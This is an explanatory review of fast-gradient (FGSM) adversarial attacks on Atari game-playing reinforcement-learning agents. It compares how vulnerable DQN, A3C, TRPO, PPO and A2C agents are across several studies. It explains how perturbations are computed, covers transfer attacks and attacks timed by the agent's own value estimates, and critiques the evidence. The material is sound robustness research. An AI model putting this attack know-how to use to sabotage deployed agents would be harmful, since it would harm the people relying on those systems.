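# How vulnerable DQN, A3C, TRPO and PPO Atari agents are to fast-gradient attacks

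## Atari agents, how they are trained, and the fast-gradient attack

An adversarial attack on a neural network is a small, computed change to the network's input that makes its output wrong. Researchers first studied these attacks in image classifiers, where a change too small for a person to notice can turn a correct label into an incorrect one. Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error guided by a numerical reward, and these agents have the same weakness. Much of the early evidence comes from agents that play games for the Atari 2600 console directly from the screen image.

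In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) applied the fast-gradient attack to agents playing four Atari games. Scores fell sharply for agents trained with DQN, A3C and TRPO, though the DQN agents seemed more fragile than the others. Later studies added A2C and PPO. Whether the 2017 ranking is credible depends partly on what the agents receive as input, what their outputs mean, and how the attack uses the network's gradients.

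### The screen image and the network

These experiments run on the Arcade Learning Environment, an emulator that lets a program play Atari games and read the screen and score. The raw screen measures 210 by 160 pixels, has a 128-colour palette and updates 60 times a second. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, describes working at full resolution as too computationally demanding. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues introduced the usual way of reducing the frames in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013). They converted each frame to greyscale, shrank it to 110 by 84 pixels and cropped it to an 84 by 84 square that roughly covers the playing area. Some later pipelines skip the crop and resize the whole frame to 84 by 84.

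A still picture of Pong shows where the ball is but not which way it is going. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as the reason for stacking several recent frames, which lets the network infer motion. The standard input is the last four grey frames, or 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 numbers. Huang and colleagues rescaled each number to run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), as did Tekgul and Marchal (2021) in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* for their DQN, PPO and A2C agents. In both studies the agent chooses an action only on every fourth frame, and the emulator repeats that action in between. One wrong choice therefore lasts a fifteenth of a second, which can be enough to miss a ball in a fast game.

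The network that processes this input is small by present standards. Its first layer slides 16 filters of 8 by 8 pixels across the image in steps of four pixels. The second slides 32 filters of 4 by 4 over the result in steps of two. Next comes a layer of 256 units, each connected to every output of the second layer. The output layer then produces one number for each available action, of which there were between 4 and 18 in the games of the 2013 paper. Every hidden unit applies a rectifier, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. As long as no unit switches on or off, the whole network is a linear function of its input.

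Huang and colleagues used this architecture for all three algorithms, so the number or size of the hidden layers cannot explain the gap they saw between DQN and the others. Network size could, however, explain differences between results from different papers. *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) describes the larger network that DQN research had adopted by then, with three filter layers of 32, 64 and 64 filters, and the DQN agents in later studies may well use that network.

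### Four ways of training

A policy is the rule that turns a screen image into an action, or into probabilities over actions. DQN is a value-based method. Its network estimates how much future score each action would bring, and the policy is based on those estimates. A3C, A2C, TRPO and PPO are policy-gradient methods, whose networks output action probabilities directly.

**DQN** (deep Q-network) trains the network to output Q-values. The Q-value of an action in a given state is the future reward to expect from taking that action and playing as well as possible afterwards, with later rewards counting slightly less than earlier ones. Training uses the Bellman equation, which says that if an action yields reward r and leads to a new state s′, its Q-value should equal r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum is over the next actions a′ and γ is the discount, commonly 0.99. For example, if a move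 earns no immediate reward and leads to a state where the highest Q-value is 5, the target for that move is 4.95. If the current estimate is 4.5, training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared difference. Mnih and colleagues stored the latest million frames of play and trained on random batches of 32, because consecutive frames are too similar to make good training data. Later versions also compute the targets with a separate copy of the network, which is updated only occasionally so that the targets don't shift at every step. To explore, the agent starts by choosing all its moves at random, and the share of random moves falls to a tenth over the first million frames. In a test, the agent takes the action with the highest Q-value, so its policy is deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same action.

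*Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2016) introduced **A3C** (asynchronous advantage actor-critic). Its network has an actor and a critic that share layers. The actor outputs a probability for each action using a softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into probabilities. The critic outputs a single number V(s), which estimates the future reward from state s. After a few steps of play (at most five in the Atari experiments), the algorithm calculates the advantage by adding the rewards received to the critic's estimate for the state reached, discounting both, and subtracting the critic's estimate for the starting state. The update raises the probability of the actions taken if the advantage is positive, meaning that play went better than expected, and lowers it if the advantage is negative. Many copies of the agent play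 in parallel and send their updates to one shared network without waiting for each other, which replaces DQN's replay memory. The objective also includes a small bonus for entropy, which is higher when the probabilities are more spread out, to discourage the agent from settling too early on one action.

**A2C** is the synchronous form of A3C. It waits for every copy of the agent to finish its stretch of play, then makes one averaged update. OpenAI, describing its own implementation, found no evidence that the noise from asynchronous updates helped performance. For robustness, it seems reasonable to treat A2C as a close relative of A3C, though an attack on A2C does not directly test A3C.

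**TRPO** (trust region policy optimization) addresses a weakness of plain policy-gradient methods, in which one overlarge update can ruin a policy that was working. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, proposed that each update should maximise the average of

[π_new(a|s) / π_old(a|s)] · A(s, a)

over recent play, where π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s and A is the advantage, while the new policy stays close to the old one. The measure of closeness is the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions agree and grows as they part; its average over the visited states must stay under a fixed limit. Huang and colleagues set that limit at 0.01 and collected 100,000 steps of play for each update.

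**PPO** (proximal policy optimization) pursues the same aim with simpler machinery. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, dropped the explicit constraint and changed the objective so that large moves stop paying. Write ρ for the ratio π_new(a|s) / π_old(a|s). For each recorded action, PPO maximises

min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) · A ),

where clip replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest end of it (0.8 and 1.2 were the settings that scored best in the paper's tests on simulated robots). If an action turned out well, the objective rises as the action becomes more probable, but only up to 1.2 times its old probability. Beyond that there is nothing to gain. The minimum makes the rule one-sided, since it removes the reward for moving too far while keeping the full penalty for moving in a harmful direction. This allows several passes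 of training over the same batch of play. On Atari the paper used the policy network of A3C.

None of these four policy-gradient methods uses its critic at test time. The network outputs a probability for each action, and an experimenter can either sample an action from these probabilities or always take the most probable one. An agent that samples will sometimes depart from its preferred action even without an attack, and will sometimes still take that action when attacked.

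### The attack in the linear case

The fast-gradient attack, usually known by the initials FGSM (fast gradient sign method), dates from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Their derivation starts from the simplest possible model, a weighted sum of the inputs:

g(x) = w · x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ.

An attacker may add a perturbation η to the input, on condition that no single entry changes by more than ε. The output then moves by w · η, which is the sum of the terms wᵢηᵢ. Each term involves only one input, so the attacker can maximise each separately. The largest value that wᵢηᵢ can take is ε|wᵢ|, and the attacker reaches it by setting ηᵢ to +ε where the weight is positive and to −ε where it is negative. In short,

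η = ε · sign(w), and the output moves by ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

The limit ε applies to each input separately, but the effects add up across inputs. With n inputs and a mean absolute weight of m, the shift is εmn, so it grows in proportion to n.

An Atari input has n = 28,224 values. If the weights have an average magnitude of m = 0.01, a number invented for illustration, and ε = 0.001, the attack shifts the output by 0.001 × 0.01 × 28,224, or about 0.28. No pixel changes by more than a thousandth of the range from black to white, which is too little to see. Yet an output that was the highest by less than 0.28 may now fall below the second highest, if that second output doesn't change.

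Random changes of the same size do almost nothing, because their effects mostly cancel. If every weight in the illustration has size exactly 0.01 and the signs of η are chosen by coin toss, the average shift is zero and the typical shift (one standard deviation) is 0.001 × 0.01 × √28,224, or about 0.0017. The computed perturbation produces a shift 168 times as large as this typical shift because its signs agree with those of the weights. An attacker must know the weights, or guess them well, to produce that agreement.

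A deep network has no single list of weights that maps input to output. It does have a gradient, which tells how a chosen quantity responds to a tiny change in each input. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced w with the gradient of the network's loss J, a number that is low when the output is right and high when it is wrong:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)).

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for the input and y for the output the loss treats as correct. The attack takes one forward pass through the network, one backward pass and one addition. Tekgul and Marchal found that this computation took about 1.3 milliseconds on a Pong agent trained with DQN and about 2.1 milliseconds on PPO and A2C agents, less than the 17 milliseconds between successive frames of the game.

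Goodfellow and colleagues also argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave so linearly. This explanation has held up less well than the attack method. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) located exactly where image classifiers switch from one linear piece to another. The original image and its fast-gradient counterpart lay on different pieces, and there were more switches along the attack direction than along random ones, which contradicts the assumption that the network is linear around the input. The fast-gradient formula gives the most harmful perturbation of a linear model, but only approximates it for a deep network. A large drop in an Atari agent's score under the attack shows that the agent is vulnerable, but a small drop may mean either that it is robust or that the gradient at the starting point was a poor guide to harmful perturbations.

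### From image labels to actions

In image classification y is the true label. A game supplies no label for the right move, so Huang and colleagues took the agent's own preferred action in its place. They assumed, in other words, that a trained agent plays well and that pushing it off its first choice will hurt. Their loss is the cross-entropy between the agent's output and a distribution that puts all its weight on that action. Written out, with a* for the preferred action,

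J = −log π(a*|x).

Raising J lowers the probability of a*. The attack pushes the agent towards whichever other action the network's gradients make easiest to reach, without using the score or selecting the worst alternative. It does this at every step of the game, whether or not the choice of action matters.

For A3C, A2C, TRPO and PPO this works as it stands, since their networks already produce π. DQN needs an extra step. Its policy puts all the weight on the action with the highest Q-value, and a tiny change to the pixels almost never alters which action that is. The policy's output is therefore flat around nearly every input, the gradient is zero, and the formula returns no direction at all. Huang and colleagues got round this by passing the Q-values through a softmax:

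p(a) = exp(Q(a)/T) / Σ exp(Q(b)/T),

where the sum runs over all actions b and T is the temperature, which they set to 1. With Q-values of 2.0, 1.9 and 1.0, for example, the softmax gives probabilities of about 0.44, 0.40 and 0.16. These vary smoothly with the pixels even while the ranking of the actions stays the same. The softmax exists only inside the attacker's calculation, and the agent goes on choosing the highest Q-value.

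With T = 1 the gradient of the loss comes out as

∇J = Σ p(b) · (∇Q(b) − ∇Q(a*)),

so the attack tries to raise the rival actions and lower the preferred one, giving more weight to rivals that are already close. The same expression holds for a policy-gradient agent if Q stands for the numbers that enter its final softmax. In that case, however, training has fixed the scale of those numbers relative to the softmax. For DQN the attacker picks the temperature, a choice that later bears on whether the two families have faced an equally strong attack.

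All this assumes a white-box attack, in which the attacker can read the target network's weights. An attacker without that access can train a separate agent on the same game, compute the perturbation on that agent and apply it to the target. This is called a transfer attack. In both versions, the perturbation covers all 28,224 input numbers, three quarters of which belong to earlier frames already in the agent's memory. Tekgul and Marchal point out that the attacker has to overwrite those stored frames too. This makes the attack less plausible as a way to sabotage an agent in use, though it is still a fair way to measure how sensitive a network is.

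### How large a change, and how much damage

Digital images usually store each pixel in 8 bits, which allows 256 levels. On a scale from 0 to 1, one step between levels is 1/255, or about 0.0039. If a pixel starts on one of these levels and moves by less than half a step, about 0.002, rounding to 8 bits restores its original value. Saving an image perturbed at ε = 0.001 in 8 bits therefore removes the perturbation, yet Huang and colleagues found that a perturbation of this size often cut an agent's score by half or more. An attacker using such a small perturbation has to change the decimal numbers entering the network rather than the stored 8-bit screen. Tekgul and Marchal used ε up to 0.01, about two and a half steps, in their main comparison of attacks on Atari agents, and up to 0.05, nearly thirteen steps, in their tests of defences.

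Values of ε from different papers are comparable only if the input scale is the same. In the best-known picture from Goodfellow and colleagues, ε is 0.007, which they describe as the size of the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after their classifier converts pixels to numbers. On the Atari scale, 0.007 would be nearly twice the step between adjacent 8-bit pixel values.

Huang and colleagues also tried versions of the attack that limit the total change instead of the change per pixel. One version allows a total change of ε times the number of inputs and concentrates it on the few inputs with the most influence. With ε = 0.001, the total is about 28, enough to turn 28 of the 28,224 inputs from black to white. A person might notice that, so attacks with the same ε may not be equally visible across versions. Unless stated otherwise, ε here means the limit per pixel.

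The measure of damage is the return, the total score an agent collects in one episode. The return is the game's own score with no discount, whereas DQN training, as Mnih and colleagues designed it, counts every gain as +1 and every loss as −1 and discounts future rewards. Huang and colleagues averaged the return over ten episodes, as did Tekgul and Marchal. The clean return is the return when nobody tampers with the input.

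Raw returns do not compare well between agents, because the algorithms reach very different levels to begin with. Mnih and colleagues, in their 2016 tables, list a clean return of about 15,730 in Space Invaders for a feed-forward A3C agent and about 1,450 for DQN. In Pong the order is reversed, with 5.6 for A3C and 16.2 for DQN. A loss of 1,000 points in Space Invaders would be a scratch for the first agent and a disaster for the second. Relative loss puts them on one scale:

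relative loss = (clean return − return under attack) / (clean return − lowest possible score).

The relative loss is 0 when the attack does nothing and 1 when the agent ends up with the worst score the game allows. Taking zero as the lowest score, the 1,000-point loss is a relative loss of 0.06 for the A3C agent and 0.69 for the DQN agent. The second term in the denominator matters most in Pong, where the score is the difference between the two players' points and runs from −21 to 21. If an agent falls from 21 to 0, dividing the points lost by its original score gives a loss of 100 per cent, although the agent still draws level with its opponent. Its relative loss is 0.5. In games such as Space Invaders, where even random button-pressing earns some points, an attack can wipe out everything an agent has learned and still leave the relative loss below 1.

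## The 2017 experiment comparing DQN, A3C and TRPO

In February 2017, Huang and colleagues released what they presented as the first study of adversarial examples against trained reinforcement learning agents. An earlier technical report had looked at an adversary who interferes during training.

Agents might respond to attacks differently from image classifiers. A classifier learns from a fixed set of pictures, whereas an agent gathers its own training data by playing, so the training algorithm and even the random starting weights affect which screens it sees. Two agents that play Pong equally well could therefore rely on quite different features of the image. Some algorithms might then produce agents that are harder to fool than others, and a perturbation computed on one agent might fail against another. The experiment tested both possibilities.

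### The games and the trained agents

The four games were Chopper Command, in which the player flies a helicopter and shoots down enemy aircraft; Pong, a simple form of table tennis; Seaquest, in which a submarine rescues divers and shoots sharks and other submarines; and Space Invaders, in which the player shoots rows of descending aliens. Huang and colleagues chose them for variety and noted that Chopper Command and Space Invaders have multiple enemies.

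The researchers trained five agents for each combination of game and algorithm, each from a different random initialisation, for a total of 60 training runs. They kept only agents that performed within 80 per cent of the maximum score over the last ten training iterations, and at most three per combination. Some combinations, including Seaquest with A3C, had only one qualifying agent. With twelve combinations, the results come from at most 34 agents.

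Discarding weak agents makes sense because the attack is based on the assumption that the agent's preferred action is a good one, and because an agent that never learned to play has little score to lose. But the results then describe only successful training runs, so we can't infer from them how an average A3C or DQN run would respond.

All the agents used the same network, but other parts of their training differed. The TRPO agents came from a parallel version of the code in rllab, a research framework, while the DQN and A3C agents came from two separate outside programs. The TRPO and A3C agents each trained for 200 million steps, TRPO in 2,000 iterations of 100,000 steps and A3C in 200 iterations of 1,000,000. This took between one and a half and two days. For DQN, Huang and colleagues give a training time of two days and an epoch length of 100,000 steps, but not the total number of steps.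 Reaching 200 million steps in two days would have required nearly 1,200 steps per second, so the DQN agents probably had much less practice despite a similar training time.

### Three limits on the perturbation

Huang and colleagues ran three versions of the fast-gradient attack, each with its own limit on the size of the perturbation. To make the versions comparable, they set each limit to the size of a perturbation that changes every pixel by ε. Below, g is the gradient of the attacker's loss with respect to the input, and d is the number of inputs, 28,224.

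- The **per-pixel limit** (the ℓ∞ norm) gives the original fast-gradient attack, ε · sign(g).
- The **Euclidean limit** (the ℓ2 norm) applies to the square root of the summed squared changes, which may not exceed ε√d, or 168ε for an Atari input. The best perturbation is proportional to g itself, so influential pixels change more than the others.
- The **total limit** (the ℓ1 norm) allows absolute changes that add up to εd. The attacker starts with the pixel that has the largest gradient, pushes it all the way to black or white, and moves on to the next until the budget runs out.

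The type of limit affects how much an attack raises the loss. Suppose an input has four entries, the gradient entries have sizes 8, 1, 1 and 0, and ε is 0.01. The per-pixel attack raises the loss by 0.01 × (8 + 1 + 1 + 0) = 0.10. The Euclidean attack can move the input a distance of 0.01 × √4 = 0.02, which raises the loss by 0.02 × √66, or about 0.16. The attack with a total limit can put its whole change of 0.04 into the most influential entry, which raises the loss by 0.04 × 8 = 0.32. If the four gradient entries had equal sizes, all three attacks would raise the loss by the same amount.

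This ordering holds for any gradient because every perturbation that satisfies the per-pixel limit also satisfies the Euclidean limit, and every perturbation that satisfies the Euclidean limit also satisfies the total limit. An attacker with the total limit therefore has the most perturbations to choose from and, as long as the network behaves linearly, does at least as much damage as attackers with the other two limits. Huang and colleagues found that this attack caused the largest drops in score at a given ε, sometimes by altering only a few pixels. The result confirms that much of the influence on the agent's decisions comes from a few pixels.

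Two pictures of a DQN agent playing Pong illustrate the difference between limiting the change to each pixel and limiting the total change. In both, the agent chooses a good move on the original screen but misses the ball once the attacker changes the input. *Adversarial attack and defense in reinforcement learning*, an article in the journal *Cybersecurity*, reports that the paddle stayed still under the per-pixel attack when it should have moved down, and moved down under the total limit when it should have moved up. In the per-pixel case, the original and altered screens would be identical after conversion to 8 bits. Under the total limit, the perturbation added a fake ball below the real one, so a person might understand the agent's mistake.

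### Losses in the four games

The attacks substantially lowered the scores of agents trained with all three algorithms, on all four games. Huang and colleagues report that the per-pixel attack at ε = 0.001 cut performance by half or more in "many cases", but don't list those cases. The paper shows returns only as curves, so it gives no exact scores, such as TRPO's on Seaquest at a given ε.

Losing half the score is a milder failure in Pong, where scores can be negative, than in a game whose lowest score is zero. A Pong agent that falls from 20 to 10 still wins comfortably, and its relative loss is about 0.24.

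Huang and colleagues wrote that "policies trained with DQN are more susceptible", especially to per-pixel perturbations on Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. In their introduction, they wrote more cautiously that A3C and TRPO agents "seem" more resistant. They did not include Chopper Command among the games where the gap stood out, and they did not rank A3C against TRPO. Later papers that cite this experiment as evidence that DQN is the most fragile algorithm rely on a comparison that was clearest in three games and under one of the three perturbation limits.

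### The strength of the evidence for the ranking

The experiment is strong evidence that all three algorithms can produce vulnerable agents, since a few examples are enough to show that a weakness exists, and this one appeared across four games and three training methods. Ranking the algorithms requires a claim about typical agents. A handful of training runs can support that claim only if the gap between algorithms is large compared with the differences between runs of the same algorithm.

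In Seaquest, one of the three games in which DQN seemed clearly worse, only one A3C agent met the selection rule. Averaging over ten episodes gives a better estimate of how that agent plays, but it can't show whether another A3C agent would have resisted the attacks equally well. Huang and colleagues report no significance test for the gap between algorithms in any game. Later experiments with more agents would be needed to measure how much results vary between training runs.

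The reported training times suggest that the DQN agents had less practice, which might partly explain their fragility. The three programs may also have differed in details that the paper does not describe. The results do not separate these influences from the effect of learning Q-values instead of action probabilities.

How the agents chose their actions during the test also matters. Huang and colleagues describe the policies that A3C and TRPO learn as stochastic and specify that DQN agents remain deterministic at test time. This contrast suggests that the A3C and TRPO agents sampled their actions from the network's probabilities, but Huang and colleagues never state this. The default settings of the outside code they used would not confirm it either, because they fitted that code into their own framework.

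Sampling could make an agent look more robust without making its network any less sensitive. Suppose a policy gives the right move a probability of 0.6 and the wrong move 0.4, and an attack swaps the two numbers. An agent that always takes the most probable action goes from always making the right move to never making it, while an agent that samples goes from making it 60 per cent of the time to 40 per cent. Sampling makes little difference if training has made the policy nearly certain, because swapping 0.99 and 0.01 ruins both kinds of agent. It would make the most difference when several moves have similar probabilities. Separating the two explanations would require testing the same A3C or TRPO agents both with sampling and with the most probable action, and the paper reports no such test.

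Huang and colleagues chose a fast attack, explaining that exploratory research often uses one even if it succeeds somewhat less often than slower methods. The measured loss for each agent is therefore closer to a minimum than to the worst that an attacker could achieve. Two agents that lose different amounts under this attack might lose similar amounts under a stronger one.

The 2017 experiment did not include PPO because Schulman, Wolski and colleagues published it later that year. The experiment therefore provides no evidence about PPO's vulnerability. PPO resembles TRPO in its aim and A3C in its network, so its results might be similar, but this is a guess.

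### Perturbations computed on other agents

In the second half of the experiment, the attacker had no access to the target's weights. Huang and colleagues distinguished two cases. In transfer across policies, the attacker knows the training algorithm, its settings and the network architecture, and lacks only the random initialisation. In transfer across algorithms, the attacker doesn't know the training algorithm or its settings either, and computes the perturbations on an agent trained by a different method, such as an A3C or TRPO agent when the target is a DQN agent.

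The experiment covered every available pairing of attacker and target. Three agents trained with the same algorithm on the same game give six pairings, because each can be the source of perturbations for the other two. Pairing those three as targets with up to six agents trained with the other two algorithms gives up to eighteen more. Where only one agent qualified, as for A3C on Seaquest, transfer within the algorithm could not be tested.

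The attacks weakened as the attacker knew less about the target. Perturbations computed on the target itself did the most damage, followed by those from another agent trained with the same algorithm, then those from an agent trained with a different algorithm. Even the perturbations from a different algorithm significantly reduced the score in most games, particularly at larger ε. For most combinations of game and algorithm, the attack with a limit on the total perturbation was nearly as effective across algorithms as with full access to the target.

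These results suggest that DQN, A3C and TRPO agents are sensitive to some of the same patterns on the screen. If the agents learned unrelated features, a perturbation tuned to one network would act on another much like random noise and do little harm at these sizes, but it often works. The fake ball in Pong may explain why the attack with a total limit succeeds. Any agent that has learned to follow the ball may react to a spot that looks like one, however the agent was trained.

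Transfer could also have tested the ranking more fairly. With full access, the attacker computes a different perturbation for each target and has to pass DQN's Q-values through a softmax with a temperature that the attacker chooses. If an experimenter instead computed the perturbations on one TRPO agent and applied them to both A3C and DQN agents, the attack would not be tuned to either target, so a larger performance drop for DQN would be harder to attribute to the softmax. Huang and colleagues tested pairings of this kind, but they discuss only how transfer compares with full access and do not say in the text whether DQN agents were again the most fragile.

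The attacker in these tests lacked only some information about the target. All three algorithms used the same architecture, so even transfer across algorithms took place between networks of the same shape. The attacker could also train on the same game and change the exact numbers that entered the network. *Manipulating Neural Policies with Adversarial Observations* objects to this last assumption because the input is an internal state of the agent and may result from complex preprocessing. Access to that state is more plausible for an attacker who can already read the weights than for an outsider who can only tamper with what the game displays.

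### Computed changes compared with random noise

A drop in score under attack does not by itself show that the computed direction of the change caused it, because the agents might fail under any disturbance of the same size. Huang and colleagues report no comparison with random noise, but Kos and Song report one in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies* (2017), an independent study submitted to the same workshop.

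They used A3C on Pong alone, with smaller frames of 42 by 42 pixels, or 1,764 numbers per frame. They trained the agent until it achieved the best possible reward for several episodes, then disturbed every frame with either a fast-gradient attack or random noise. The attack used the same kind of loss as above. The noise added to each pixel a number drawn uniformly between 0 and a maximum β.

Noise with β up to 0.02 had little effect on the score, while noise with β of 0.05 or more severely damaged it. The fast-gradient attack succeeded at much lower levels, and the plots for the comparison use ε = 0.001 and ε = 0.005. Kos and Song describe the advantage as "an order of magnitude" in their summary and "orders of magnitude" in their results. The noise setting β = 0.05 is ten times ε = 0.005 and fifty times ε = 0.001.

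The two scales differ slightly, because β is the maximum change to a pixel and ε is the change to every pixel. Noise with β = 0.02 changes a pixel by 0.01 on average, which is twice the change made by the attack at ε = 0.005. Yet the agent tolerated the noise and failed under the attack. The size of the change therefore can't explain the damage, so the direction must matter.

The noise could only brighten pixels. A better control would randomly add or subtract exactly ε at each pixel with equal probability, which would match the size of the attack and leave the average brightness about the same. The brightening probably doesn't undermine the conclusion, though, because it gave the noise another way to disturb the agent, and the weaker noise was still harmless.

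Kos and Song then tested how often an attacker needs to act. Perturbing only every tenth frame was not very effective. But when they computed a new perturbation every tenth frame and reused it on the frames in between, the attack worked as well as computing a new one for every frame. A perturbation that harms the agent on one frame evidently keeps harming it on the next few, perhaps because most of the Pong screen stays the same. The size of the perturbation in these tests is unclear, because the text gives ε as 0.001 and the plot titles give 0.005.

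Kos and Song also used the agent's critic to time the attack, perturbing frames only when its estimate of future reward exceeded 1.4. This estimate tends to rise when the agent is close to winning a point. The timed attack perturbed about 120 frames per episode, compared with 125 for the attack on every tenth frame, and did far more damage. In a comparison of algorithms, two agents that make the same number of wrong moves may therefore end up with very different returns, depending on when the errors happen. *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) develops the same idea with both DQN and A3C agents.

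To see how an attack changes the agent's choice, Kos and Song altered a single frame by varying amounts in two directions at once, along the computed perturbation and along a random direction at right angles to it. At each point they sampled the A3C policy seven times and recorded the most common action. The resulting map was a patchwork in which small steps led from one action to another. Pong's six actions have only three distinct effects (up, down and no movement), so an attack can change the action without changing the paddle's movement. The map remained fragmented even after they merged actions with the same effect.

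Finally, Kos and Song continued training the agent while adding either random noise or fast-gradient perturbations to every frame. With enough of either, the agent became more resistant to the attack, including to perturbations larger and smaller than those used in training. They tested agents re-trained at ε = 0.005, for example, at 0.001 and 0.01. So two A3C agents trained on the same game can differ greatly in their resistance to the same attack, depending on the frames used in training. The map of actions did not become smoother, and seemed more fragmented. Kos and Song called these results preliminary and warned that the re-trained agents might still be vulnerable to slower attacks that use repeated optimisation to find the best perturbation.

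## Later experiments that repeat the fast-gradient attack, with PPO included

Nobody seems to have repeated the 2017 experiment exactly, with several DQN, A3C and TRPO agents on the same four games. Later studies use the same attack on a different mix of algorithms and games. Tekgul and Marchal (2021, revised 2022) compared DQN, PPO and A2C. *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance* (Fujimoto, Suetterlein and colleagues, 2024; workshop version 2023) compared A2C and PPO. Outside Atari, *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control* (Dabholkar, Hare and colleagues, 2023) compared A3C and PPO in a strategy game.

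| Study | Algorithms | Games | Agents per algorithm and game | More fragile algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | DQN, A3C, TRPO | Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest, Space Invaders | 1 to 3 | DQN |
| Tekgul and Marchal | DQN, PPO, A2C | Pong, Breakout, Freeway | 1 | None named |
| Fujimoto and colleagues | A2C, PPO | Nine Atari games | 1 | PPO, under constant attack |
| Dabholkar and colleagues | A3C, PPO | Two StarCraft II scenarios | 1 | Undecided |

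Of the three later studies, only the one by Tekgul and Marchal includes DQN and can therefore test whether value-based agents are more fragile than policy-gradient agents. Pong is the only game it shares with the 2017 experiment. The A2C and PPO comparison covers nine games, including Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders, where DQN had looked worst, but it has no DQN agent. None of the three studies includes TRPO, so the 2017 experiment is apparently the only direct evidence about it.

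*Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) also covers DQN and PPO agents on Atari, but its experiments use perturbations computed on other networks, and agents hardened with random noise during training. They therefore don't repeat the white-box attack on ordinary agents.

### DQN, PPO and A2C on three games

Tekgul and Marchal trained nine agents, one for each combination of algorithm and game. Besides Pong, they used Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and Freeway, in which the player guides a chicken across a busy road and scores a point for each crossing. All nine agents used the larger network that DQN research had adopted by 2015. The researchers built all the agents and attacks in one software setup, which removes a weakness of the 2017 experiment, where the three algorithms came from three separate programs. However, the 2017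 experiment had up to three agents per combination instead of one.

The experiment compared FGSM, at ε up to 0.01, with random noise and with four attacks that need less computation because they reuse one perturbation over many frames. FGSM was the most effective attack. Random noise caused no significant drop in performance. Kos and Song had found the same with A3C on Pong, and this experiment extends their result to three more algorithms and two more games.

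In the study's tests of undefended DQN agents on two games, FGSM at ε = 0.01 reduced the return on Pong from 21 to −21 in all ten episodes. It reduced the return on Freeway from 34 to 0, and the relative loss was 1 in both games. Increasing ε further did no additional harm on Pong, where the average return was −19.9 at ε = 0.02 and −20.5 at ε = 0.05. This small recovery is probably not meaningful, since a difference of about a point is within the variation between episodes.

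DQN agents are very fragile by these numbers, but we can't tell from them whether DQN agents are more fragile than the others, because the others collapsed too. Tekgul and Marchal report that at ε = 0.01 all the computed attacks completely destroyed the agents' performance, except for the PPO agent on Freeway. An agent that had already failed at ε = 0.001 would get the same lowest score at ε = 0.01 as one that failed only at ε = 0.009.

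Any ranking of the algorithms could therefore appear only at smaller perturbations. The paper plots those returns without tabulating them, and its text does not rank the three algorithms. The second strongest attack, which adds one precomputed perturbation to every input, cut the return by more than half in all nine cases once ε reached 0.004. FGSM was stronger, so it had presumably done at least as much damage by then. Any large gap between DQN and the policy-gradient agents would have to lie mostly below 0.004, which is about one intensity step in an 8-bit image.

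#### The exception on Freeway

The PPO agent's survival on Freeway may not show that PPO withstands FGSM, because the reported exception covers all five computed attacks together. Tekgul and Marchal also built a detector that raises an alarm when an agent's sequence of actions departs from normal play, and its results hint that the agent survived other attacks instead. For PPO on Freeway, the detector caught every episode under FGSM, but only half under one of the attacks that need less computation and 60 per cent under another. The researchers attribute these misses to the attacks changing few actions, as few as 20 to 30 per cent in some episodes, and leaving the return high.

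The PPO agent therefore probably resisted the two attacks that need less computation, rather than FGSM. Both average the gradient over several frames and reuse the result, and Tekgul and Marchal suggest that one of them had not collected enough information on Freeway to work for the rest of the episode. The evidence is indirect, because a detector can catch an attack that does only moderate damage. Still, it would be unwise to cite the exception as evidence that PPO resists FGSM.

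#### Two DQN agents with opposite results

In the same study, Tekgul and Marchal also tested downloaded DQN agents whose training had penalised changes in behaviour under small perturbations (ε = 1/255). On Pong, under FGSM at ε = 0.01, such an agent still scored a perfect 21, while the ordinary DQN agent scored −21. At ε = 0.02 the protected agent's average score fell to −14.6, a relative loss of 0.85, and at ε = 0.05 it lost every point.

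At ε = 0.01, two agents trained with the same basic algorithm on the same game therefore ended up at opposite ends of the scale. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the protected agent also sees one frame at a time instead of four. Ordinary training runs would presumably differ much less. But the result shows that learning Q-values does not by itself make an agent fail at this perturbation size, and that how the agent learns them can decide the outcome.

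### Which output the attack pushed on

A fair comparison requires attacking the output that determines the action. This is the Q-values for DQN and the actor's probabilities for PPO and A2C, as in the 2017 method. An attack on the critic changes pixels to lower V(s), which harms the agent only if those changes also disturb the actor, for instance through layers the actor and critic share.

Tekgul and Marchal don't say explicitly which output FGSM used for the PPO and A2C agents on Atari. They describe attacks in games with a fixed set of actions, in general, as lowering Q(s, a) for the preferred action. For their own precomputed attacks, they write that the attacker copies the critic and obtains Q(s, a) by calculating V(s) for each action. An ordinary critic can't give a separate value for each action, because its output depends only on the state. An attacker could try each action and evaluate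 the resulting state, but this would require returning to the earlier state each time, which the paper rules out.

"Q" is more plausibly shorthand for whatever numbers the network outputs for the actions. One of the attack formulas takes the logarithm of Q for the chosen action, which makes sense for a probability but not for a Q-value, which can be negative. Tekgul and Marchal's 2022 conference slides also show a network labelled "policy, Q function" with the outputs 0.15, 0.65 and 0.20, which sum to 1 as probabilities do. If this reading is right, FGSM attacked the actor, and the comparison with DQN is about as fair as the one in 2017.

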